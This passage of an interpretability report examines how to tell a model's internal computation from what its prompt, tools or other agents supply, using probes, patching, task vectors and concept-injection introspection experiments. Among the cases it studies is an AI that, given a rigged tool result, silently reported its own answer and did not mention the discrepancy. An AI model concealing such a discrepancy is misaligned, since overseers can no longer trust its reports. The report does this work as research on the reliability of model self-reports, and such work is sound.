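Another drawback of conflicts is that the model must handle a contradiction that most prompts don't contain. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoided this by making only one source available at a time. They chose names from Wikipedia passages and tested whether each of three open models could supply them without the passage. If a model could supply a name, they removed every mention of it, so the model had to recall it. If it couldn't, they left the name in and removed a different one. Each prompt ended with a cue for the model to give the name.

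They scored their probes by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. At the first token of the answer, a linear probe that combined all layers scored 0.91–0.92. At the last token of the name, the best probes scored 0.95–0.96. Two text baselines, one using word counts and the other a small language model's representation of the passage, scored about 0.65–0.67.

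These baselines could be stronger. By design, the name is in the passage when the model reads it and absent when the model recalls it, so a program that searched the passage for the model's answer would label nearly every example correctly without using activations. The probe might be doing something similar, because at the first answer token the network has already received the start of its answer as input, and attention can find the same word earlier in the prompt.

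Brink and colleagues tested this possibility with decoys. They took questions that the model could answer from memory and added an unrelated paragraph that happened to contain the answer. The linear probe's score fell to 0.724, and the score of a probe with a hidden layer fell to 0.541, close to chance. Both probes had evidently relied partly on whether the answer appeared in the text, the linear one less so. The test is imperfect because the model might actually have taken the answer from the decoy paragraph. With unrelated paragraphs in general, the probe classified 92% of answers as coming from memory, so it doesn't just detect the presence of a passage.

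The probe also transferred to prompts with conflicting facts, scoring 0.77–0.81. An older probe by Tighidet and colleagues scored 0.64–0.76 on the same prompts. The older result may be more informative for tracing, because that probe reads the last token of the prompt, before the model starts its answer. It can't succeed by matching a written answer to the passage, so the activations probably do favour one source before the answer begins. However, the older probe had the advantage of training on conflicting facts, and it may have learned to recognise which kinds of fact the model tends to reject in a conflict.

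Activations would be most useful when the passage and the weights contain the same answer, because searching the text can't show which one the model used. The probe attributed 87.1% of such answers to the passage, but nobody has independent labels for these cases, and a probe that just detected a matching word would give a similar figure. An experimenter could check by patching, which would leave the text unchanged but replace the activations at the name in the passage with those of another name. If the model then answered with the other name, it was reading the answer from that part of the passage.

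Tracing a behaviour to one feature of a long transcript is even harder. In a test on its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript, a behaviour and a proposed change, and asked for the probability that the change would alter the behaviour. In some conditions, Opus could also make five calls to a tool that reads the target model's activations. None of the three tools tested improved predictions over the transcript alone, and this held for two target models and three families of predictor. All three tools had helped in earlier auditing exercises, so they do extract useful information, but in this task a capable model could apparently get most of it from the transcript.

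### Examples that become a single vector

Some prompts supply a pattern instead of a fact. Given "hot → cold, tall → short, fast →", a model will usually output "slow". The word "opposite" isn't in the prompt, so the network has to derive the rule from the examples.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson showed in 2023 that, for many simple rules of this kind, a model compresses the examples into one activation, which they called a *task vector*. To find it, an experimenter runs the prompt with the examples and stores the activation at the last arrow in a middle layer. The experimenter then inserts it at the arrow in the same layer while the model runs a new prompt, "big →", with no examples. If the model outputs "small", the vector carried the rule, not the answer, because the first prompt didn't contain "big".

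The two tests from the start of this report give different results for the same rule. Changing the examples changes the output, so its coherence is scaffolded. But the patched run contains no examples and still follows the rule, so the structure is internal from that layer upwards. Both results are correct because they apply to different stages. The prompt supplied the examples, the lower layers turned them into a rule, and the upper layers applied it. Calling the result "just prompting" leaves out the middle step, which a text edit can't isolate.

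This also limits what one can conclude from a successful patch. An experimenter who found the vector but didn't vary the prompt could easily conclude that the model had set itself a task. A task vector counts as coordination only if several computations use it. To test that, one could prompt the model for two answers under the same rule, patch the vector once, and check whether both answers change.

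### Content that an instruction puts in the network

An instruction can determine what a network represents even when the represented content doesn't appear in the output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. In the middle of "crookedly", the J-lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers. In the last few layers, the readout switched to the rest of "crookedly".

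When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the readouts showed "nine" in earlier layers and "seven" in later ones. Neither number was in the prompt or the output. The network therefore supplied both results for the problem in the prompt, in the order the calculation needs them. The readouts alone don't show that "seven" came from "nine", but replacing "nine" with "eight" in the activations and checking whether "six" appears would test it.

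Anyone who reads the instruction could guess "orange" and "seven", so these readouts reveal nothing about the content that a text baseline would miss. They do show where and when the network represents that content. They also provide little evidence that the model deliberately holds a thought. Without any instruction, the target concept appeared close to 0% of the time. An instruction to ignore it produced some activity, though much less than an instruction to think about it, and mentioning the concept could work almost as well as asking the model to focus on it. Attention to a word in the prompt may explain a good part of the effect.

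The effect also appears in models other than Claude, including small ones. In 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters, activations during copying resembled a concept more closely when the model was told to think about it than when it was told not to. The difference showed no clear trend with model size. Its presence in such small models fits a simple mechanism, in which the instruction marks a word as worth attending to while the model writes.

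*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also reports a subtler version of the experiment, in which the prompt doesn't name the concept. The model read the same passage after one of two questions. One asked for the next word, which had to be an adjective, and the other asked what part of speech the next word would be. Words for "adjective" appeared in the J-lens at three positions in the passage when the question was about the part of speech, and at none when it was about the word itself. Since the passage was the same, the question must have caused the difference. But the model correctly predicted an adjective in both cases, so it was using the property either way, and the question affected only whether a readable label for it appeared. An empty J-lens readout is therefore weak evidence that the network isn't using a property.

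### Tool results as text

*Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2026) distinguishes tool results from retrieved documents, partly because a model can't know a result until the tool has run. That reason applies only to forward passes before the call, since in any later pass the result is ordinary input text.

Patching can trace a supplied string through the network. *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (2026) tested models on finding the right place in a body of code. The clean input included a line giving the correct location, and the altered input gave a wrong location in the same number of tokens. In three Qwen3 models, restoring the clean activations at that line's positions recovered a median of 85–98% of the difference between the runs in the first three quarters of the layers. In the last quarter, restoring them at the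 final positions recovered 90–92%. The information about the location therefore stayed at the line's positions for most of the network's depth and reached the final positions, where the model makes its decision, only in the late layers.

The experiment traced a scaffold, but not in two Gemma models, which failed a requirement the researchers had set in advance. Finding the attention heads responsible was harder. Disabling the ten heads with the largest effect specifically reduced correct first actions only in the 32-billion-parameter model. In the 4-billion-parameter model, it shifted the logits without changing the action, and in the smallest model, it also stopped the model from calling tools.

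### Replacing a tool's result with a wrong one

The coding experiment shows that the supplied answer reached the model, but not whether the model had an answer of its own. To test this, one can ask the model for a value it can probably compute, rig the tool to return a different value, and look for the correct one in the activations.

Suppose a calculator returns 97 for 36 + 59 instead of 95. The model's activations at the question's tokens can't depend on that result, because attention doesn't reach later tokens. If a probe can read 95 from those activations, the network computed the sum without the tool, provided that the model hadn't already written 95 and the probe isn't doing the addition itself.

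| Model reports | 95 readable before the tool's reply | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | No | The model relied on the tool |
| 97 | Yes | The tool's text overrode an internal result |
| 95 | Yes | The internal result may have overridden the tool |
| 95 | No | The model computed 95 later, or the probe missed it |

The third row has "may" because the model could still have recomputed 95 after the reply. Overwriting the earlier result, say with 93, and leaving the text unchanged would show whether it did. If the model then reported 93, it used the earlier result instead of recomputing.

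Existing probes can read out information suitable for this kind of tracing. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that probes can recover the answer a model is going to give and the correct answer, and that the two can be used to predict mistakes. The probes were near chance in early layers and much better in later ones, which makes it less likely that they were just adding up the numbers in the prompt. But the experiment tested only arithmetic, with no tool output that could contradict the model's answer.

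Most work on wrong tool results looks only at behaviour. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, put faults into the tools of six models over 1,920 trials. The models treated an explicit error message as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials in which nothing was wrong, so a good share of the 58.8% may be false alarms. To detect a plausible wrong value, a model needs something to compare it with, but we can't tell from the behavioural figures whether it used its own result or a clue elsewhere in the text.

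Models also reject correct tool results. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined mathematics problems in which the model's reasoning contradicted the tool. For each of four models on each of four datasets, at least 15% of errors were cases where the tool was right and the model kept its own answer. These models reason in writing, so the answer they kept was presumably often already in the transcript. In those cases, the model chose between two texts rather than overriding a scaffold with internal computation.

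Cheng and colleagues compared answers from separate runs, one with an instruction to use only internal memory and one with an instruction to use only tools. The two answers disagreed in 14.1% of cases for GPT-4o and 83.2% for a small Llama model. GPT-4o was right only with the tool in 7.2% of cases and only from memory in 2.7%. The small model was right only with the tool in 1.2% of cases and only from memory in 38.1%, probably because it used the tools badly. These results show that the answer depends on whether the model uses memory or tools, but they don't show whether the memory answer was present in the network during the run with the tool.

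There is little evidence from activations. The clearest case is a single transcript in Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

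The researchers examined the activations with a *natural language autoencoder*, a verbaliser trained so that a second model can reconstruct the activation from its description. The descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 in advance and went back to it instead of using the tool's 492. These descriptions often contain false details, so the researchers checked them with an attribution graph. It showed features for "ends with 91" active while Opus was reading the problem, before it called the tool. At the final answer, attention drew on both this earlier result and the tool's output, but the earlier result had more influence.

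This puts the transcript in the third row of the table, and it is good evidence that an unspoken result can override a scaffold. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues selected it because the behaviour was odd, so we can't infer from it how often this happens. An attribution graph also only estimates influence, so a more direct test would be to suppress the "ends with 91" features at the question and check whether Opus then reports 492.

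### Ten copies of a model guessing numbers

In an ordinary setup, instances of a model that work together don't pass activations to each other. Each has its own cache, and only text links them. Their coordination is therefore scaffolded by this report's definition, however well they work together. It is still an open question whether a measure of coordination detects more than a shared response to the same text.

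In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents play a guessing game. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see each other's guesses and didn't know how many others there were. After each round, they were all told whether the total was too high or too low. If the agents all react the same way, the total keeps jumping past the target, so it helps if they behave differently from one another.

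Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. The first gave the agents only the rules. The second also gave each agent a persona, with a name, an occupation and personality traits. The third added an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

He then asked whether the group's error $V$, the total minus the target, predicts its own next value better than the individual guesses $X_1, \dots, X_{10}$ do:

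$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{10} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}).$$

A positive $S$ indicates synergy, information that the guesses carry only in combination. A second statistic, *Total Stability*, measures how well the guesses of three agents jointly predict the next error:

$$\text{Total Stability} = \frac{I(X_{i,t}, X_{j,t}, X_{k,t};\, V_{t+1})}{H(V)},$$

where $H(V)$ is the entropy of the error, that is, how unpredictable it is. Riedl took the median over all groups of three.

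Short series make such estimates too high, so he compared them with shuffled data. One shuffle mixed up which agent made which guess. Another shifted the agents' series in time relative to each other, which broke only the alignment between agents, as the matched shuffle does for attention heads. The table shows the p-values from testing whether the corrected statistics were above zero.

| Condition | Synergy $S$ | Total Stability |
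|---|---|---|
| Rules only | $1.5 \times 10^{-16}$ | 0.976 |
| Personas | $6.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.858 |
| Personas and instruction to think about others | 0.02 | $2.9 \times 10^{-14}$ |

Synergy was above zero in every condition, including the one with no prompt for coordination, and a separate test on pairs of agents gave the same result. Riedl and Rosas later reported that the results held under two definitions of redundancy, though Riedl also wrote the earlier paper. The evidence for synergy comes from pooling many groups. When groups were tested individually, only about 3.5% had a p-value below 0.05 for $S$, fewer than the 5% expected by chance.

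Total Stability rose above zero only with the instruction to think about others. Since Riedl assigned the conditions at random and used the same model throughout, this one added instruction must have caused the change. Riedl and Rosas describe the instruction as moving the group from a chaotic state to a stable one. However, the groups' success rates didn't differ significantly between conditions. Riedl found that synergy and redundancy together predicted success, though neither did alone, but the evidence that the instruction improved success by raising synergy was borderline ($p = 0.053$).

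Agents can produce a high Total Stability without taking account of each other. If every agent lowers its guess after "too high" and raises it after "too low", their current guesses help predict the direction of the next error, even though each agent has only followed the feedback. A third agent's guess would then add little information beyond the first two, which is what Riedl found in the condition with the instruction. He concludes that the agents aligned with the feedback to the group as a whole and didn't form more complex combinations.

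The time-shift shuffle can't exclude this explanation, because shifting the agents' series destroys the alignment caused by the common message along with any other. A shared reaction to the message therefore still counts as a positive result. Riedl also used a baseline without synergy between agents, which helps with the synergy scores. To test the role of the message directly, one could send each agent the feedback from a different group. Any alignment that survived would have to come from the agents' similar weights and prompts.

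These measures use only the agents' guesses, so they can't show what happened inside the agents. An agent that follows the instruction might estimate the others' guesses and use that estimate to choose its own, or it might just adopt a more cautious style. Riedl repeated the game with Llama 3.1 70B, whose activations can be inspected and whose groups succeeded about as often as GPT-4.1's. In that model, an experimenter could look for such an estimate just before the guess, replace it with a higher one, and check whether the agent lowers its own number to compensate.

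## Can a model's reports about itself count as evidence?

A model's description of how it reached an answer is not good evidence by itself, because the model could produce it without any information about its activations. After answering "8" to the question about the animal that spins webs, a model may well write that it first identified a spider and then recalled how many legs spiders have. Asked about its thinking in general, it may write that everything comes together in a single connected whole. Its training text contains many descriptions of people reasoning in steps, and the prompt often suggests which description the user expects. The model can also infer a plausible method from its own answer, as any outside reader could.

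Even a correct self-description may come from training. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that says it is a transformer because it learned to say so, not because it inspected its architecture. He therefore requires a report to be *grounded* as well as accurate, meaning that it would change if the internal state it describes changed. The state must also influence the report internally, not through text the model has already written. Together, the grounding and internal-influence requirements amount to a patching test in which the output is a self-description. Lindsey adds that the report should draw on a representation of the state itself, not just on an impulse to output a certain word, but his experiments test this only indirectly.

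### Injecting a concept

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested Claude models with a method called *concept injection*:

1. He recorded the residual stream just before the model's reply to a prompt such as "Tell me about bread". He then subtracted the average of the same activation over 100 other words, which leaves a *concept vector* for bread: $v_c = h(c) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_w h(w)$.
2. He told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it and would do so on half of the trials.
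3. On injection trials, software added a multiple of $v_c$ to the residual stream at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply.
4. The question was whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.
5. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. A coherent reply counted as a success if it claimed detection and then named the right concept, in that order.

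The order matters because the added vector makes the model more likely to write about bread anyway. If it mentioned bread first, it could infer the injection from its own text.

With 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way up the network. The 20% is probably slightly high because it comes from the best of many settings. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one. That result is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 3%, so a correct report is still good evidence that an injection took place. A "no" is much weaker evidence that there was no injection, since the model missed or misdescribed most injections.

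Lindsey also checked whether the vectors push the model towards "yes" in general. He injected them while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found no increase in affirmative answers. The model might also claim detection because this lets it talk about the concept. When the prompt invited the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, the detection rate was 18%, about the same as before. Random vectors had an effect only at a much greater strength, and then in 9 of 100 trials.

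The wording of the prompt strongly affected the models' reports. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the rate of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had detected the injected concept. Some model variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals often claimed to detect injections that had not happened. Without trials in which nothing was injected, their frequent claims could look like a better ability to detect injections.

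### Internal content, text and words the model did not choose

An injected vector might act like extra text, as if the model had read the word "bread" in its input. To test this, Lindsey injected a concept at the tokens of an unrelated sentence, then asked the model either to repeat the sentence or to name the word it thought about while reading it. All the models did both correctly far more often than chance would predict, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. The model can therefore represent both the sentence and the injected concept at the same positions, and the question determines which one later computations retrieve. This is weaker evidence of self-monitoring than the detection test, since a model asked for any word may just output the one the vector promotes.

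Another experiment more closely tests whether a model can tell text it wrote from text supplied to it. Lindsey gave the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but wrote the reply himself, for example "bread" after a sentence unrelated to bread. When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. If he injected the vector for "bread" at the tokens of the earlier sentence, the model more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Injecting the same vector after the word, at the tokens of the follow-up question, had no similar effect.

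The text was the same with and without the injection, so the model's answer about its intention depended partly on activations from before the word appeared. These remained in the cache, where later attention could compare them with the written word. But Lindsey had chosen the word, so the answer was false. A report can therefore depend on internal states and still be wrong about where the text came from.

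### Predicting activations from the topic of a sentence

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) criticises two kinds of experiment on self-report. In one, from *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish sentences that describe a moral violation from those that do not. They then sorted sentences into two classes by how far their activations extended in the probe's direction, gave the model labelled examples, and had it classify new sentences. They took good performance as a sign that the model could monitor its own activations.

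However, the classes largely matched the moral content of the sentences, which the model can judge from the text. Singh and colleagues removed this match by shuffling the moral labels before training the probe. The resulting direction still sorts activations into two definite classes, but the classes no longer correspond to an obvious property of the sentences. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from well above chance to nearly what it would get by always choosing the more common class. A 70B version and a Qwen model gave similar results.

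In another version of the task, the classes came from the directions along which the activations varied most. As a text baseline, Singh and colleagues used a probe that was given only the bottom-layer embeddings, averaged over the sentence. The probe did as well as the model or better.

They found the same weakness in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), in which a false statement in the prompt contradicted a fact the model knew. Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B had to predict which of three classes described how strongly their own activations represented each of the two answers. The models were right 42–54% of the time. A probe that saw only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50–57% of the time, which shows that this accuracy is possible without any access to the model's later activations. It doesn't show that the models relied on the names,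 because the probe had 450 training examples and the models had only 30 in the prompt.

These controls remove the evidence that a model has access to its activations, but they don't prove that it lacks access. Shuffled labels may produce a direction that no later layer uses, and a model could have access to some of its activations but not to that direction.

### Does the model detect an injection or just something unusual?

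Concept injection does not have this problem, because nobody can tell from the text whether an injection took place. Singh and colleagues object that every injected trial is also unusual, so a model could succeed by detecting any irregularity. They added a third condition, *gaslight*, which leaves the activations unchanged but uses the prompt to tell the model that it is obsessed with a concept.

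When the only options were "injection" and "no injection", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B detected injections with few false alarms, much as Claude had, but they often labelled the gaslight trials as injections. When given a separate option for a manipulated prompt, Llama performed near chance and favoured "injection", while Qwen favoured "no intervention". Singh and colleagues conclude that success with two options is compatible with a general sensitivity to irregularity, but they do not claim that the models lack introspection.

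The two-option result is the weaker part of this argument, because the models had no correct label for a manipulated prompt. The three-option result is limited in a different way, because the manipulating sentences were in the prompt and a careful reader could identify those trials without access to activations. If a model fails even there, it may be handling the whole task badly. Singh and colleagues also acknowledge that a system could monitor the content of its states without registering what caused them.

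A report that depends on an irregular activation helps locate where a result was computed, because it shows that an internal change affects the output while the input text stays fixed. It doesn't show that the model represents its own states. Singh and colleagues give the example of a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation vector exceeds a threshold. Such a rule could be very reliable without monitoring anything except that length.

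### Asking where the injection was

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a task designed to address several of these objections. The prompt lists ten labelled words. The researchers inject a concept vector at one of them or at none, and the model has to output that word's label or "none". They read the answer from the logits for the first output token, so the model can't infer the answer from its own reply, and no second model has to grade it.

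The table gives results for words labelled 0 to 9. The first three columns show how often the model named the affected position. Random guessing would be correct 10% of the time.

| Model | Concept vector | Random vector of equal length | Concept word inserted as text | Correct "none" without injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 48% | 1% | 1% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 7% | 10% | 70% |
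| Gemma 3 12B | 84% | 0% | 3% | 93% |

If the models responded to any kind of disturbance, the random vectors should have led to more reports than trials without any injection, but they didn't. Inserting the concept word into the list also had little effect, so an out-of-place word isn't enough to produce a report. These results count against the broadest version of the irregularity objection, but they still allow a narrower one, in which the models respond to unusual activity in particular directions.

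The accuracy figures do not apply to concepts in general, because Zou and colleagues screened a large vocabulary and kept the 300 concepts whose positions the models reported best. They did not screen the random vectors. They also injected vectors three to six times as long as the original activations. In Llama and Gemma, they injected these vectors at the first layer, so the intervention resembles an edit to the input, although one that no actual word could produce.

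The researchers also traced how the injected change affects the answer. Restoring 32 attention heads in the middle layers to their values from a run without injection made the models output "none" more often. One or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. When the researchers gave the middle-layer heads values from an injection at one position and the later heads values from an injection at another, the models named the later heads' position in 38–40% of trials and the middle-layer heads' position in 3–5%. Reporting a change and locating it thus depend on partly separate components.

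Other studies also separate detecting an injection from naming the concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models can detect an injection without identifying its content. It tested 821 concepts in two large open models and scored each claimed detection as correct, wrong or too vague. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found largely distinct mechanisms for the two tasks, and evidence that a simple push towards answering yes does not explain detection in the open models it studied. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) concludes that yes-or-no detection is confounded in small models, and tests for such a push with factual questions whose answer is no. The control that worked for Claude therefore has to be repeated for each model.

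### Which part of a representation reaches the report

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examines which part of an activation affects what a model reports. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers swapped the J-lens directions for "soccer", the model's choice, and "rugby" at every token position, and the model named rugby instead.

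They then took ordinary concept vectors, derived much as in Lindsey's experiments, and split each into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part was the best approximation of the vector using 16 J-lens directions, and it accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance. The researchers rescaled the two parts to equal length and repeated the swaps, using target words that were initially outside the model's ten most probable outputs.

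| What the researchers swapped | Target reached the top five outputs |
|---|---|
| Pure J-lens directions | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

The method selects J-lens directions in a way that guarantees they have some effect, so the remainder's small effect is more informative. That effect fell to zero when the researchers also held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values, which prevented later layers from writing the concept back into the J-space. In this task, therefore, the concept influenced the report through the J-space.

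The J-space part has 6–7% of the variance, so it is about a quarter as long as the whole vector. Rescaling the two parts to equal length therefore made it nearly four times as strong, relative to the remainder, as it is in the original vector. The 59% and 5% come from equally large changes, so they do not measure how much each part contributes to an ordinary report.

These results also don't show that reports are accurate in general. The swap determines what the model names, but "I was thinking of rugby" may still be a poor account of how it reached its answer. The network can also use information that has no readable label in the J-space, as in the earlier example of the adjective, so a report might describe the J-space correctly and still leave out what decided the answer.

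A related test shows why the concept a model names should be compared with what it names when nothing is injected. The researchers started Sonnet 4.5's reply with a claim to have detected an injected thought. With nothing injected, the model's most probable guess at the thought was "elephant". Injecting the direction for "lightning" into the user's message made the model name lightning at that point in the reply, but not earlier. The answer "lightning" is therefore more informative here than "elephant" would be.

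### When a report adds evidence

A model's report about itself can add evidence if the researchers changed a known internal state, because they can then check the report against that change. The text must be the same in the runs they compare, including anything the model wrote before the report. The answer should also be specific, such as one position out of ten, because a general push towards "yes" could produce a correct "yes" but not a correct position. A control perturbation of the same size should not produce the same report. The experiment by Zou and colleagues meets all four conditions, at least for its selected concepts.

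Meeting these criteria supports a claim about the kind of state the researchers changed. It doesn't make the model's unprompted descriptions of its reasoning reliable, because in ordinary use there is no known change to check them against. Lindsey also points out that models never encounter injections during training, so how they respond to one may not reflect how they report on naturally occurring states.

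The spider question could be a more natural test. A researcher could write "8" as the model's answer and then ask which animal it had in mind. The reply "spider" would not be evidence of an internal result, because the model could infer it from the words "spins webs" in the question. The researcher could then replace "spider" with "ant" in the activations at the original question and leave the text unchanged, including the "8". If the model then answered "ant", while a control swap of equal size still produced "spider", the report would depend on the internal result and not just on the text. If the same swap also changed the leg count to 6 when the model generated the count itself, the count and the report would both depend on that result.
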